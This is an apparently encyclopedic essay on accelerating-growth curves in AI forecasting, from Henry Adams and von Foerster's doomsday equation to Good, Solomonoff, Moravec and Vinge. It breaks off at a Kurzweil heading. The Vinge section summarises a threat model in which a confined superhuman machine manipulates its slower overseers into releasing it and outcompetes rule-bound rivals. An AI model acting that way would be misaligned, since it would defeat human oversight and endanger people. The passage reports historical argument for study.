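# Accelerating-returns curves and their influence on AI risk forecasting

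## What an accelerating-returns curve is

An accelerating-returns curve is a graph of technical progress that gets steeper over time. Forecasters extend it past the present to predict what machines will do. The name comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who proposed a law of accelerating returns, under which technology speeds up exponentially because people use the tools from each stage to build the next. Kurzweil and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used such curves to argue that machines would surpass people within decades. Forecasters who worry about advanced AI now draw rising curves of the computing power used in AI systems and of what those systems can do.

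Readers of the newer graphs disagree about how to interpret them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took them at face value in a 165-page essay. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes the essay's advice to "trust the trendlines" and its claim that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The economist John Quiggin found the argument familiar. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, responded to the current debate about AI and economic growth by reprinting Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and remarked that it "previewed nearly all of the claims we've been reading lately". Six weeks later, Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, reprinted the review with a milder verdict. Quiggin allowed that AI might take over the economy, but thought it slightly more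 likely that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others much as they are, and added that nobody could tell for sure.

Critics can also reject the new graphs on measurement grounds alone, whatever they think of Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared popular forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google and found that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than the forecasts imply.

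### Trend extrapolation and log scales

Both sides are arguing about trend extrapolation, or predicting a quantity by continuing the curve its past values follow. The method has a good record in many fields, but in AI it can err in either direction. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI systems already perform at some minimal level. Someone who relied on it alone would badly underestimate progress on tasks that AI cannot yet do at all.

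Most graphs in this dispute use a log scale. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal factors rather than equal amounts, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, as 10, 20 and 30 are on an ordinary axis. A quantity that doubles every year climbs the same distance every year, so its graph is a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. For example, a line that rises by a factor of ten every 3.3 years shows a quantity that doubles annually. An upward bend means growth is faster than exponential, and a downward bend means it is slower.

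The logarithmic scale is legitimate because, on an ordinary axis, the last few points of a fast-growing series dwarf everything before them, and a short stretch of the curve can look like a straight line. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), Kurzweil made the second point to a San Francisco audience that year while showing exponential graphs of chip speed, data storage, internet traffic and the cost of reading genes.

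But using a log scale also assumes that equal factors are equal steps. This hardly matters for transistors, which anyone can count, but it matters a good deal for ability. The best-known recent graph, from the evaluation group METR, shows the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on a log scale. A linear axis gives odd results too. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that if time horizon itself were the true measure of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined.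 The same post sets the time-horizon graph beside an index of general capability that rises in a shallow straight line over the same years, and nobody has a theory of intelligence that would settle which picture is right.

### Four shapes of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each unit of time:

N = N₀ · 2^(t/D)

Here N₀ is the starting value, t is the time since the start, and D is the constant doubling time. The formula describes a quantity that grows in proportion to its size, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest.

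In double exponential growth the growth rate itself rises exponentially:

N = A · e^(e^(bt))

On an accelerating-returns curve, a quantity doubles in less and less time but remains finite at every date. Ray Kurzweil claims that computing follows this kind of curve. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that computing power per dollar doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years around 1950 and about every year by 2004. On a log scale, such a series curves gently upwards.

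Hyperbolic growth is more violent:

N = C / (T − t)

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This curve arises when the rate of progress is proportional to the square of the level reached, as gjm, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, explains in the post *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential*. In exponential growth, the rate is proportional to the level itself. No physical quantity can become infinite, so T is best read as a date by which the formula must have failed. Any growth faster than exponential, including both of these shapes, is commonly called superexponential.

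An S-curve, which statisticians call logistic or sigmoid, flattens towards a ceiling K:

N = K / (1 + B · e^(−rt))

B sets where the curve starts, and r sets how fast it climbs. Growth is proportional to N multiplied by the unfilled share of the ceiling, 1 − N/K. While N is small, that share is close to one and the curve is nearly exponential. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling, after which each year adds less than the year before. The total number of cases in an epidemic follows this course because the infection runs out of people to infect. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the airspeed record as another example. Propellers gave way to turbojets and later engines, each of which improved until it reached its own limit. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next engine.

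### Why early data fit several curves

The table shows three invented quantities that all begin at 1 and reach 2 after four years. The exponential doubles every four years, the hyperbola is 8/(8 − t), and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10, with B = 9 and r = 0.203.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
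| 3 | 1.68 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.73 |
| 7 | 3.36 | 8.00 | 3.15 |
| 8 | 4.00 | no finite value | 3.60 |
| 16 | 16.0 | – | 7.40 |
| 24 | 64.0 | – | 9.35 |

Over the first four years the three columns never differ by more than about 7%. If the measurements have an error of 10%, an observer in year 4 cannot tell which curve the data follow. By year 7 the hyperbola has clearly separated from the other two. The exponential and the S-curve are still only about a tenth apart at year 8, although the exponential will go on to reach 64 and the S-curve will never pass 10.

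The ceiling is the hardest thing to estimate. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 can match the curve in the table at years 0 and 4 and differ from it by less than 1% in between, yet reach about 41 at year 24, when the curve in the table reaches only 9.35. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg et al., 2021) reports the same problem for S-curves generally. They fit past data very well but predict the future poorly unless the data already run from before the inflection point to after it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not fit an S-curve for this reason, since tiny changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

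The same problem arises with actual AI measurements. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curve shapes to METR's results, and all four matched the past data about equally well. The exponential predicted month-long tasks in September 2028 and a faster-growing curve predicted them in November 2027, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached them. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the initial guess.

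The fitting method can determine which type of curve appears to fit best. In 2025 another pseudonymous forum writer, Valentin2026, reported in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* that hyperbolas fit METR's data better than an exponential. Three of the fitted curves became infinite in November 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, all of which have passed. gjm noticed that the comparison was faulty because Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbolas to the raw numbers, where the large recent values dominate, and the exponential to their logarithms, where the same percentage error counts equally at every point. When both curves were fitted to the raw numbers, the exponential had about half the error of the hyperbola that gjm checked. Valentin2026 agreed and corrected the post.

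S-curve forecasters have also been wrong. Every exponential must end, but that fact doesn't tell them when. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and placed its inflection point in June 2025, already in the past. The paper said that data alone could not rule out either shape and that it aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. That point is fair and still holds, although the next model released landed well above the paper's curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* groups the episode with years of official forecasts that solar power was about to level off.

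The essay proposes Lindy's law as the default for forecasting a trend whose causes nobody understands. Under this rule, a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the usual form of the rule, a trend that has run for seven years has an x/(7 + x) chance of ending within the next x years, so its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The rule assumes that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life, which is doubtful for a graph that became famous because it was steep. Knowledge of the causes is a better basis for a forecast where it exists, and some exists for AI, such as how fast companies can build data centres.

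### Moore's law and three measures of computing

The best-known causes are in hardware, where the standard reference is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, made this observation in the 1960s. It describes an industry trend and is not a law of nature. People often use the name for any steady improvement in computers, which conflates three quantities that can change independently.

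Moore's law, strictly, is about the number of transistors on a chip. Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, for example calculations per second for $1,000. It can improve faster than the transistor count, since transistors may also run faster or cost less. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years and computing power every twelve months. His long-run chart of computing also uses calculations per second, as a speaker explains in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024). Transistor counts would not work for this chart, because it goes back more than a hundred years, to machines that had no transistors.

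Training compute, the quantity behind many of today's AI forecasts, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like transistor counts and price-performance, it does not measure what a model can do. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company buys ten times as many chips of the same kind and runs them equally long, training compute rises tenfold while transistor counts and price-performance stay the same. A graph of training compute therefore partly reflects spending. It may keep rising after Moore's law has slowed, or flatten for lack of money or electricity while chips keep improving.

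### The singularity and the two communities

The singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to follow. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because its value tends to infinity. The hyperbola does this, but the idea of a singularity does not require infinite growth. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing has to become infinite, and where what lies beyond is harder to know than what came before.

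This definition is so loose that people can disagree about whether the singularity has begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) replied that we are not. In September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson judged that it had started but was "wildly unevenly distributed" (quoted in Tabarrok, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, 2026).

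A singularitarian is a person who expects a singularity and wants to bring it about or steer it. Kurzweil told a San Francisco audience in 2005 that singularitarians considered him somewhat conservative, because he expected a gradual transition.

The AI safety community consists of researchers and organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its best-known public document is the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed. AI ethics critics are researchers concerned mainly with AI's present harms, and many of them distrust forecasts of superhuman machines. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are prominent examples. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists both among the writers who accuse Kurzweil of leaving science for religious argument.

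Fisher and Severini also separate the question of whether AI will transform society from whether the transformation will be good. The curves are supposed to show only whether it will happen. People who fear advanced AI and people who long for it agree on that, but they give opposite answers about whether it will be good.

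## Curves of accelerating history from Henry Adams to Vernor Vinge, 1904 to 1998

### Henry Adams and the law of squares

Writers were predicting dates from accelerating curves before anyone had built an electronic computer. The American historian Henry Adams used coal. In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter dated 1904 in *The Education of Henry Adams*, he estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of this came from better engines. By his figures, a ton of coal yielded about three times as much power in 1900 as in 1840, so the tonnage had to rise only about 21-fold. Adams thought the law was as constant as any in mechanics and saw no reason for the acceleration to slow to suit human convenience.

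Adams wanted a curve for human thought, which cannot be weighed like coal. He attempted one in a 1909 essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which appears in the posthumous collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Chemists call ice, water and steam phases of one substance, and Adams supposed that thought passes through phases too. He first tried to model its motion on a comet falling towards the sun, but the comet accelerated far too slowly. By his count, the force available to society had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, about a thousandfold increase. He settled on a "law of squares" borrowed loosely from electricity, in which each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and so lasts only the square root of its duration.

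Adams calculated his dates from the length of one phase, the mechanical phase of Galileo and Newton, which he placed between 1600 and 1900. Squaring its 300 years gives 90,000 years for the religious phase before it. The square root of 300 is about 17.5, so the electric phase after it would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4, so an "ethereal" phase would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would take 20 years and about four and a half, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025. Adams considered the difference negligible.

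The last date seems apt now only by coincidence, because the square-root rule gives different dates depending on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, the square root of 3,600 is 60, and the square root of 60 is just under 8. Counting in months therefore puts the limit of thought in 1905, four years before Adams wrote the essay. The rule also does not stop at the ethereal phase. The next two phases would last 2 years and about 1.4 years, and later ones would continue forever at roughly a year each. Adams wrote that framing the formula was a job for physicists, who should try another if his did not fit the facts. The *American Historical Review* turned the essay down.

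Adams expected that, at the limit, thought would either settle into a long stationary period, as John Stuart Mill had predicted for the economy, or gain control of forces on a cosmic scale, with consequences as surprising as the change of water into steam. He was gloomy about the second prospect. In a letter to a former student, the historian Henry Osborn Taylor, he predicted from his "ratios and curves" that morality would become police and that "explosives would reach cosmic violence".

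### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

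Ulam's recollection of his conversation with von Neumann about an "essential singularity" is a single sentence, with no graph, date or machine attached. It comes just after a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might lose interest in science altogether. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes practically every value, which is much stranger behaviour than a hyperbola's climb to infinity. It is impossible to tell whether either man meant the phrase in this exact sense.

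According to Ulam, von Neumann made forecasts by using his huge knowledge of history to extend the past through "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and would come almost immediately.

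### The doomsday equation

Two years after the obituary, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois published a curve that really did have a singularity in it. The quantity was the number of people on Earth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual equation for a population N that grows at a rate a:

dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists generally let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the result is an S-curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles follow it reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, build cities and in the end play as one team against nature, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

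a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

They left k for the data to settle, and it came out very close to 1. With k equal to 1 the growth rate is proportional to N, and the equation becomes

dN/dt = a₀N²

Dividing both sides by N² shows what happens next. The quantity 1/N falls by the same amount, a₀, every year. Something that falls in a straight line reaches zero at a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. If that date is t₀, then

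N = 1 / (a₀(t₀ − t))

which is a hyperbola. For other values of k the formula is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

The three found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the constants by least squares:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical gap between curve and data was 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues plotted the result with log scales on both axes and the years remaining until t₀ on the horizontal axis. A hyperbola plotted this way is a straight line if t₀ is right. They also ran the formula backwards and found that the population would have been one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They treated this as a joke and explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

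Putting later dates into the formula gives the forecast below. The real figures are rounded from United Nations estimates.

| Start of year | Equation (billions) | Real population (billions) | Equation ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 1.13 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

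The doomsday curve forecast population well for thirty years. If anything it was too low, since the actual population stayed above it until about 1994. The curve then rose much faster than the population, and by the start of 2026 it gave 205 billion people, when there were a little over 8 billion.

The growth rate showed the problem much earlier than the totals did. The equation sets the rate at 0.99 divided by the years left, so it must keep climbing, to 2.7% a year in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, within a decade of the paper, and had fallen to about 1.7% by 1990. The totals still matched after the mechanism had stopped working because a population with many young people keeps growing for decades after families get smaller. A close fit to a running total is therefore weak evidence that the process behind it is still operating.

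The authors also hoped to intensify a debate over population control between pessimists, who expected famine, and optimists, who trusted technology to feed everyone. They interpreted two thousand years of data as showing that the optimists were right about food, but that people would be "squeezed to death" instead. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children, perhaps through taxes or laws. Their subtitle limited the forecast to the case in which population kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years.

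The date in the title was Friday, 13 November 2026. When it arrived, Gibbs (2026) asked two scholars about it for *Newsweek*, in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, said that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the precision was a joke. The central estimate does fall in the middle of that November, but its error bars run from 2021 to 2032. The historian Alan MacEachern thought the theatrical date had sustained interest in an article whose mathematics most readers could not follow, and that the article's decline began around 1993. Low birth rates are now a concern in many countries, and Cohen said von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, but the paper discussed smaller families as something extraordinarily difficult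 that governments would have to bring about.

Economists and AI forecasters have since fitted similar hyperbolas to the history of economic output. They assume much the same feedback, in which more people have more ideas and those ideas support more people. For population, the feedback broke down when greater prosperity failed to produce more children.

### Good's argument without a curve

A machine that designs machines would not have that weak point, because it could produce successors without being persuaded to. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, made the case for such a machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

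Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

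That forecast failed, but the argument survives because it never depended on the date. It contains no data and no rate of growth, so later data could not contradict it as they did the doomsday equation, but it also implies very little about speed. Suppose each generation of machines takes a year to design the next and makes it 10% better. Growth is then exponential, with a doubling time of about seven years. Suppose instead that the improvements shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The word "explosion" fits only if the gains hold up from one generation to the next, and Good's premises do not settle whether they do.

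### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, supplied the missing rate twenty years later. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he started from the trend of computing costs halving every four years and asked how that trend would change once machines joined the people producing it.

The model has two moving quantities. One is c, the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community set at 1. The other is x, the computing power that a dollar buys, also set at 1 on the starting date. Money spent on machines enlarges the community:

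dc/dt = R · x

R is the rate of spending. At R = 1, a year's budget at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. The community in turn makes computing cheaper, at a percentage rate proportional to its size:

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

With c fixed at 1, computing power per dollar should double every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. With c at 2, it doubles every two years.

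The two equations combine into one. In a short interval x rises by A·c·x and c rises by R·x, so each unit added to c comes with (A/R)·c added to x. Summing these additions from the start gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1), and putting that back into the spending equation gives

dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1)

Once c is large, only the c² term matters, and the equation is the same as von Foerster's. For any positive budget, the community becomes infinite at a definite time, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". It comes after about 4.5 years at R = 1, 11 years at R = 0.1 and 21 years at R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. (Solomonoff's printed figures are about a tenth of a year longer.)

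To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he treated as roughly equivalent to the whole community, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. With spending of $10 million a year (R = 0.1), the model would reach infinity 11 years later, in 2036.

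Solomonoff claimed only that the community would "very likely" grow a hundredfold within those 11 years, and he did not take the infinity literally. Even this claim depends heavily on the end of the curve. In his own example, the community has doubled by year five, is nearly four times its starting size in year eight and is about twelve times that size in year ten. It passes a hundred times roughly six weeks before the infinity point, when computing costs would be halving every two weeks. If factories could not keep up with that pace, the hundredfold growth would come later than he expected.

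The assumption that research never gets harder matters even more. In Solomonoff's model, a community of a given size always delivers the same percentage improvement, however good computers already are. If the effort needed for a further 1% gain instead grows in proportion to the level already reached, the second equation becomes dx/dt = A·c, and computing power no longer becomes infinite in finite time. With R = 0.1, community and computing power both settle into exponential growth that is still rapid, doubling about every five years. Solomonoff conceded that steady improvement had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

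Solomonoff's timeline also began with a step that no curve could date, the discovery of a general theory of problem solving, which had to come before machines could do research. He thought this might take 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. Machines that could improve themselves and read English would follow, then machines as capable as a person in particular fields, and about ten years later enough of them to match the community. In an afterthought, he wrote that he might have underestimated the hardware cost of a brain by a factor of 3 to 10. He expected another error to offset this one, because a large machine whose parts share all their information should outperform the same number of separate researchers.

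### Moravec's measure of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent much of his career trying to replace guesses like Solomonoff's $10 million with a measurement. His interest began in the early 1970s, when he was programming a computer to see in three dimensions and found the machine hopelessly slow. Moravec thought artificial intelligence needed far faster computers, but his adviser John McCarthy, who had named the field, believed that existing ones were already fast enough and that only a few brilliant ideas were missing.

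His 1998 estimate starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second.
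2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each such detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions a second. That is a billion, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching a brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the weak one because it assumes that nerve tissue throughout the brain does about as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, and that programmers could write equally efficient programs for parts of the brain that nobody understands. In the same paper, Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would cut his estimate to a hundredth.

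As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the human brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This fits the estimate but is a weak test of it, because nobody had independently measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

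To turn the estimate into a date, Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 bought in 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Kurzweil would soon make this kind of price-performance chart famous. Computing per dollar grew a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. After the war it doubled every two years, then every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s, so the line bent upwards even on a log scale. Moravec expected $1,000 machines to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

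The forecast date depends heavily on the pace of doubling. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, credited Apple's new iBook, a $1,600 laptop released in 1999, with a little over 500 MIPS. That is somewhat more than 300 MIPS for $1,000, about 18 doublings short of the brain's estimated computing power. At one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a brain around 2017, at one every 18 months around 2027, and at one every two years around 2036. Because the growth is exponential, an error in the brain estimate shifts the date less. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, annual doubling makes up the difference in under seven years. This is why people who disagreed enormously about the brain could still give similar dates.

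Moravec's own record shows both effects. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, laid out how his figures had changed:

| Year of estimate | Basis | Brain, operations a second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching events in neurons and circuits | 10¹² | A million linked chips, built with Apollo-scale funding | In about ten years |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
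| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s, or about 2030 in the 2004 account |

Between *Mind Children* (1988) and 1998, Hans Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain tenfold and cut the assumed budget for the computer to a tenth. His forecast now required a dollar to buy a hundred times as much computing, but the forecast date hardly changed because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

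Moravec also had an answer for engineers who said the trend was about to end. In the mid-1970s, when details on chips were already down to 3 micrometres, experts warned that they could not shrink much further, but the industry then sped up. Articles with similar warnings appeared in 1996, when details were approaching 0.1 micrometres. Moravec observed that solutions had already existed in laboratories the first time, and he listed candidates for the second, such as quantum dots and switches made of single molecules. This is a fair reply to a particular alarm, although it is another extrapolation, since it assumes that solutions will be found again because they were found before.

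Moravec's larger claim was that machines become more capable as their hardware improves. He reported that vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100, and he expected them to perceive space roughly in three dimensions at 1,000. Programs for reading printed text had also improved as computers got faster. But he expected thinking robots to arrive later than the hardware. *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots would start to rival human intelligence, about twenty years after the computing power was due.

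Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would tie up a computer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people were plentiful and cheap, so he based his forecast on when a $1,000 machine could do it. This assumption turned out badly. AI companies have since spent far more than tens of millions of dollars training a single model, which they can copy to millions of users. As a result, training compute has grown much faster than price-performance, and forecasts based on computer prices can give dates that are too late.

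### Vinge joins the trend to a warning

Vernor Vinge was a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the column in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point nobody could see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. His complaint was partly professional, because science fiction authors could no longer set a realistic story far in the future if they could not imagine what would be living there.

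Vinge gave the longer version as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted von Neumann and Good. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected more technical advances than people would ever properly absorb.

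Vinge named four routes to such an intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that wake up, together with their users
- connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Progress on the first three depends largely on hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Vinge cited *Mind Children* for that curve. Largely on this basis, he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had already been predicting AI within thirty years for three decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

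The dates were therefore only as reliable as Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Vinge reported how much experts disagreed about it. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's view that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, so computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing the first gap would take about 15 years and the second about 50.

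Unlike most forecasters of the singularity, Vinge also described what people would see if it never came. If the larger gap was real, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right, hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer automate the design of such complicated chips. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever become self-aware. If the singularity was on its way, people should see machines take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas become commonplace ever more quickly. These signs are harder to check than a levelling curve. Vinge expected the software to need many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had far surpassed the brain.

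A hardware curve is mainly evidence about speed, which Vinge distinguished from depth. He called a mind like a person's that only runs faster "weakly superhuman". He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching one human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from people as people differ from dogs. Moravec's chart doesn't show how much computing that would take, or whether computing alone would be enough.

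The more original part of the talk concerned human survival. Good had made everything depend on the machine being docile, and Vinge thought he had not followed this through. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also saw no way to prevent such machines from being built. Every advance in automation brings so great an economic, military or even artistic advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought governments would carry on even if they were in deadly fear of the outcome.

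Vinge then considered two proposals for keeping such machines safe. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining them and examining their results before use. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one week for them would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner. He argued that the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. The second proposal was to build rules into the machine, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version.

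Vinge said that if nobody could prevent or confine these machines, the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He asked his audience to consider how people treat animals. A post-human world might still use minds of human ability as components in larger systems, and some of those minds would have a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today.

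The hardware trend supports the talk's claim that superhuman machines would come between 2005 and 2030. It has no bearing on whether confinement would fail or competition would defeat caution. Those arguments would be equally good or bad if the machines were due in 2200, though the curve made them more urgent. Someone who rejected every date in the talk would still have to answer the argument about control, and someone who accepted the dates could still think the machines would be harmless.

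Vinge believed that people could influence how the change began. He recommended more work on his third route, intelligence amplification, which included teams of people and computers, in chess tournaments for example, and better ways for people to use the internet together. He had hoped to show that this was clearly safer than building a separate machine intelligence, but by the end he claimed only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than humans, who are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

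## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and how its computing forecast fared

Moravec had a steepening curve of computer prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power, but no general theory of why the curve should continue. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text- and speech-recognition systems, proposed one.

### The law as Kurzweil stated it

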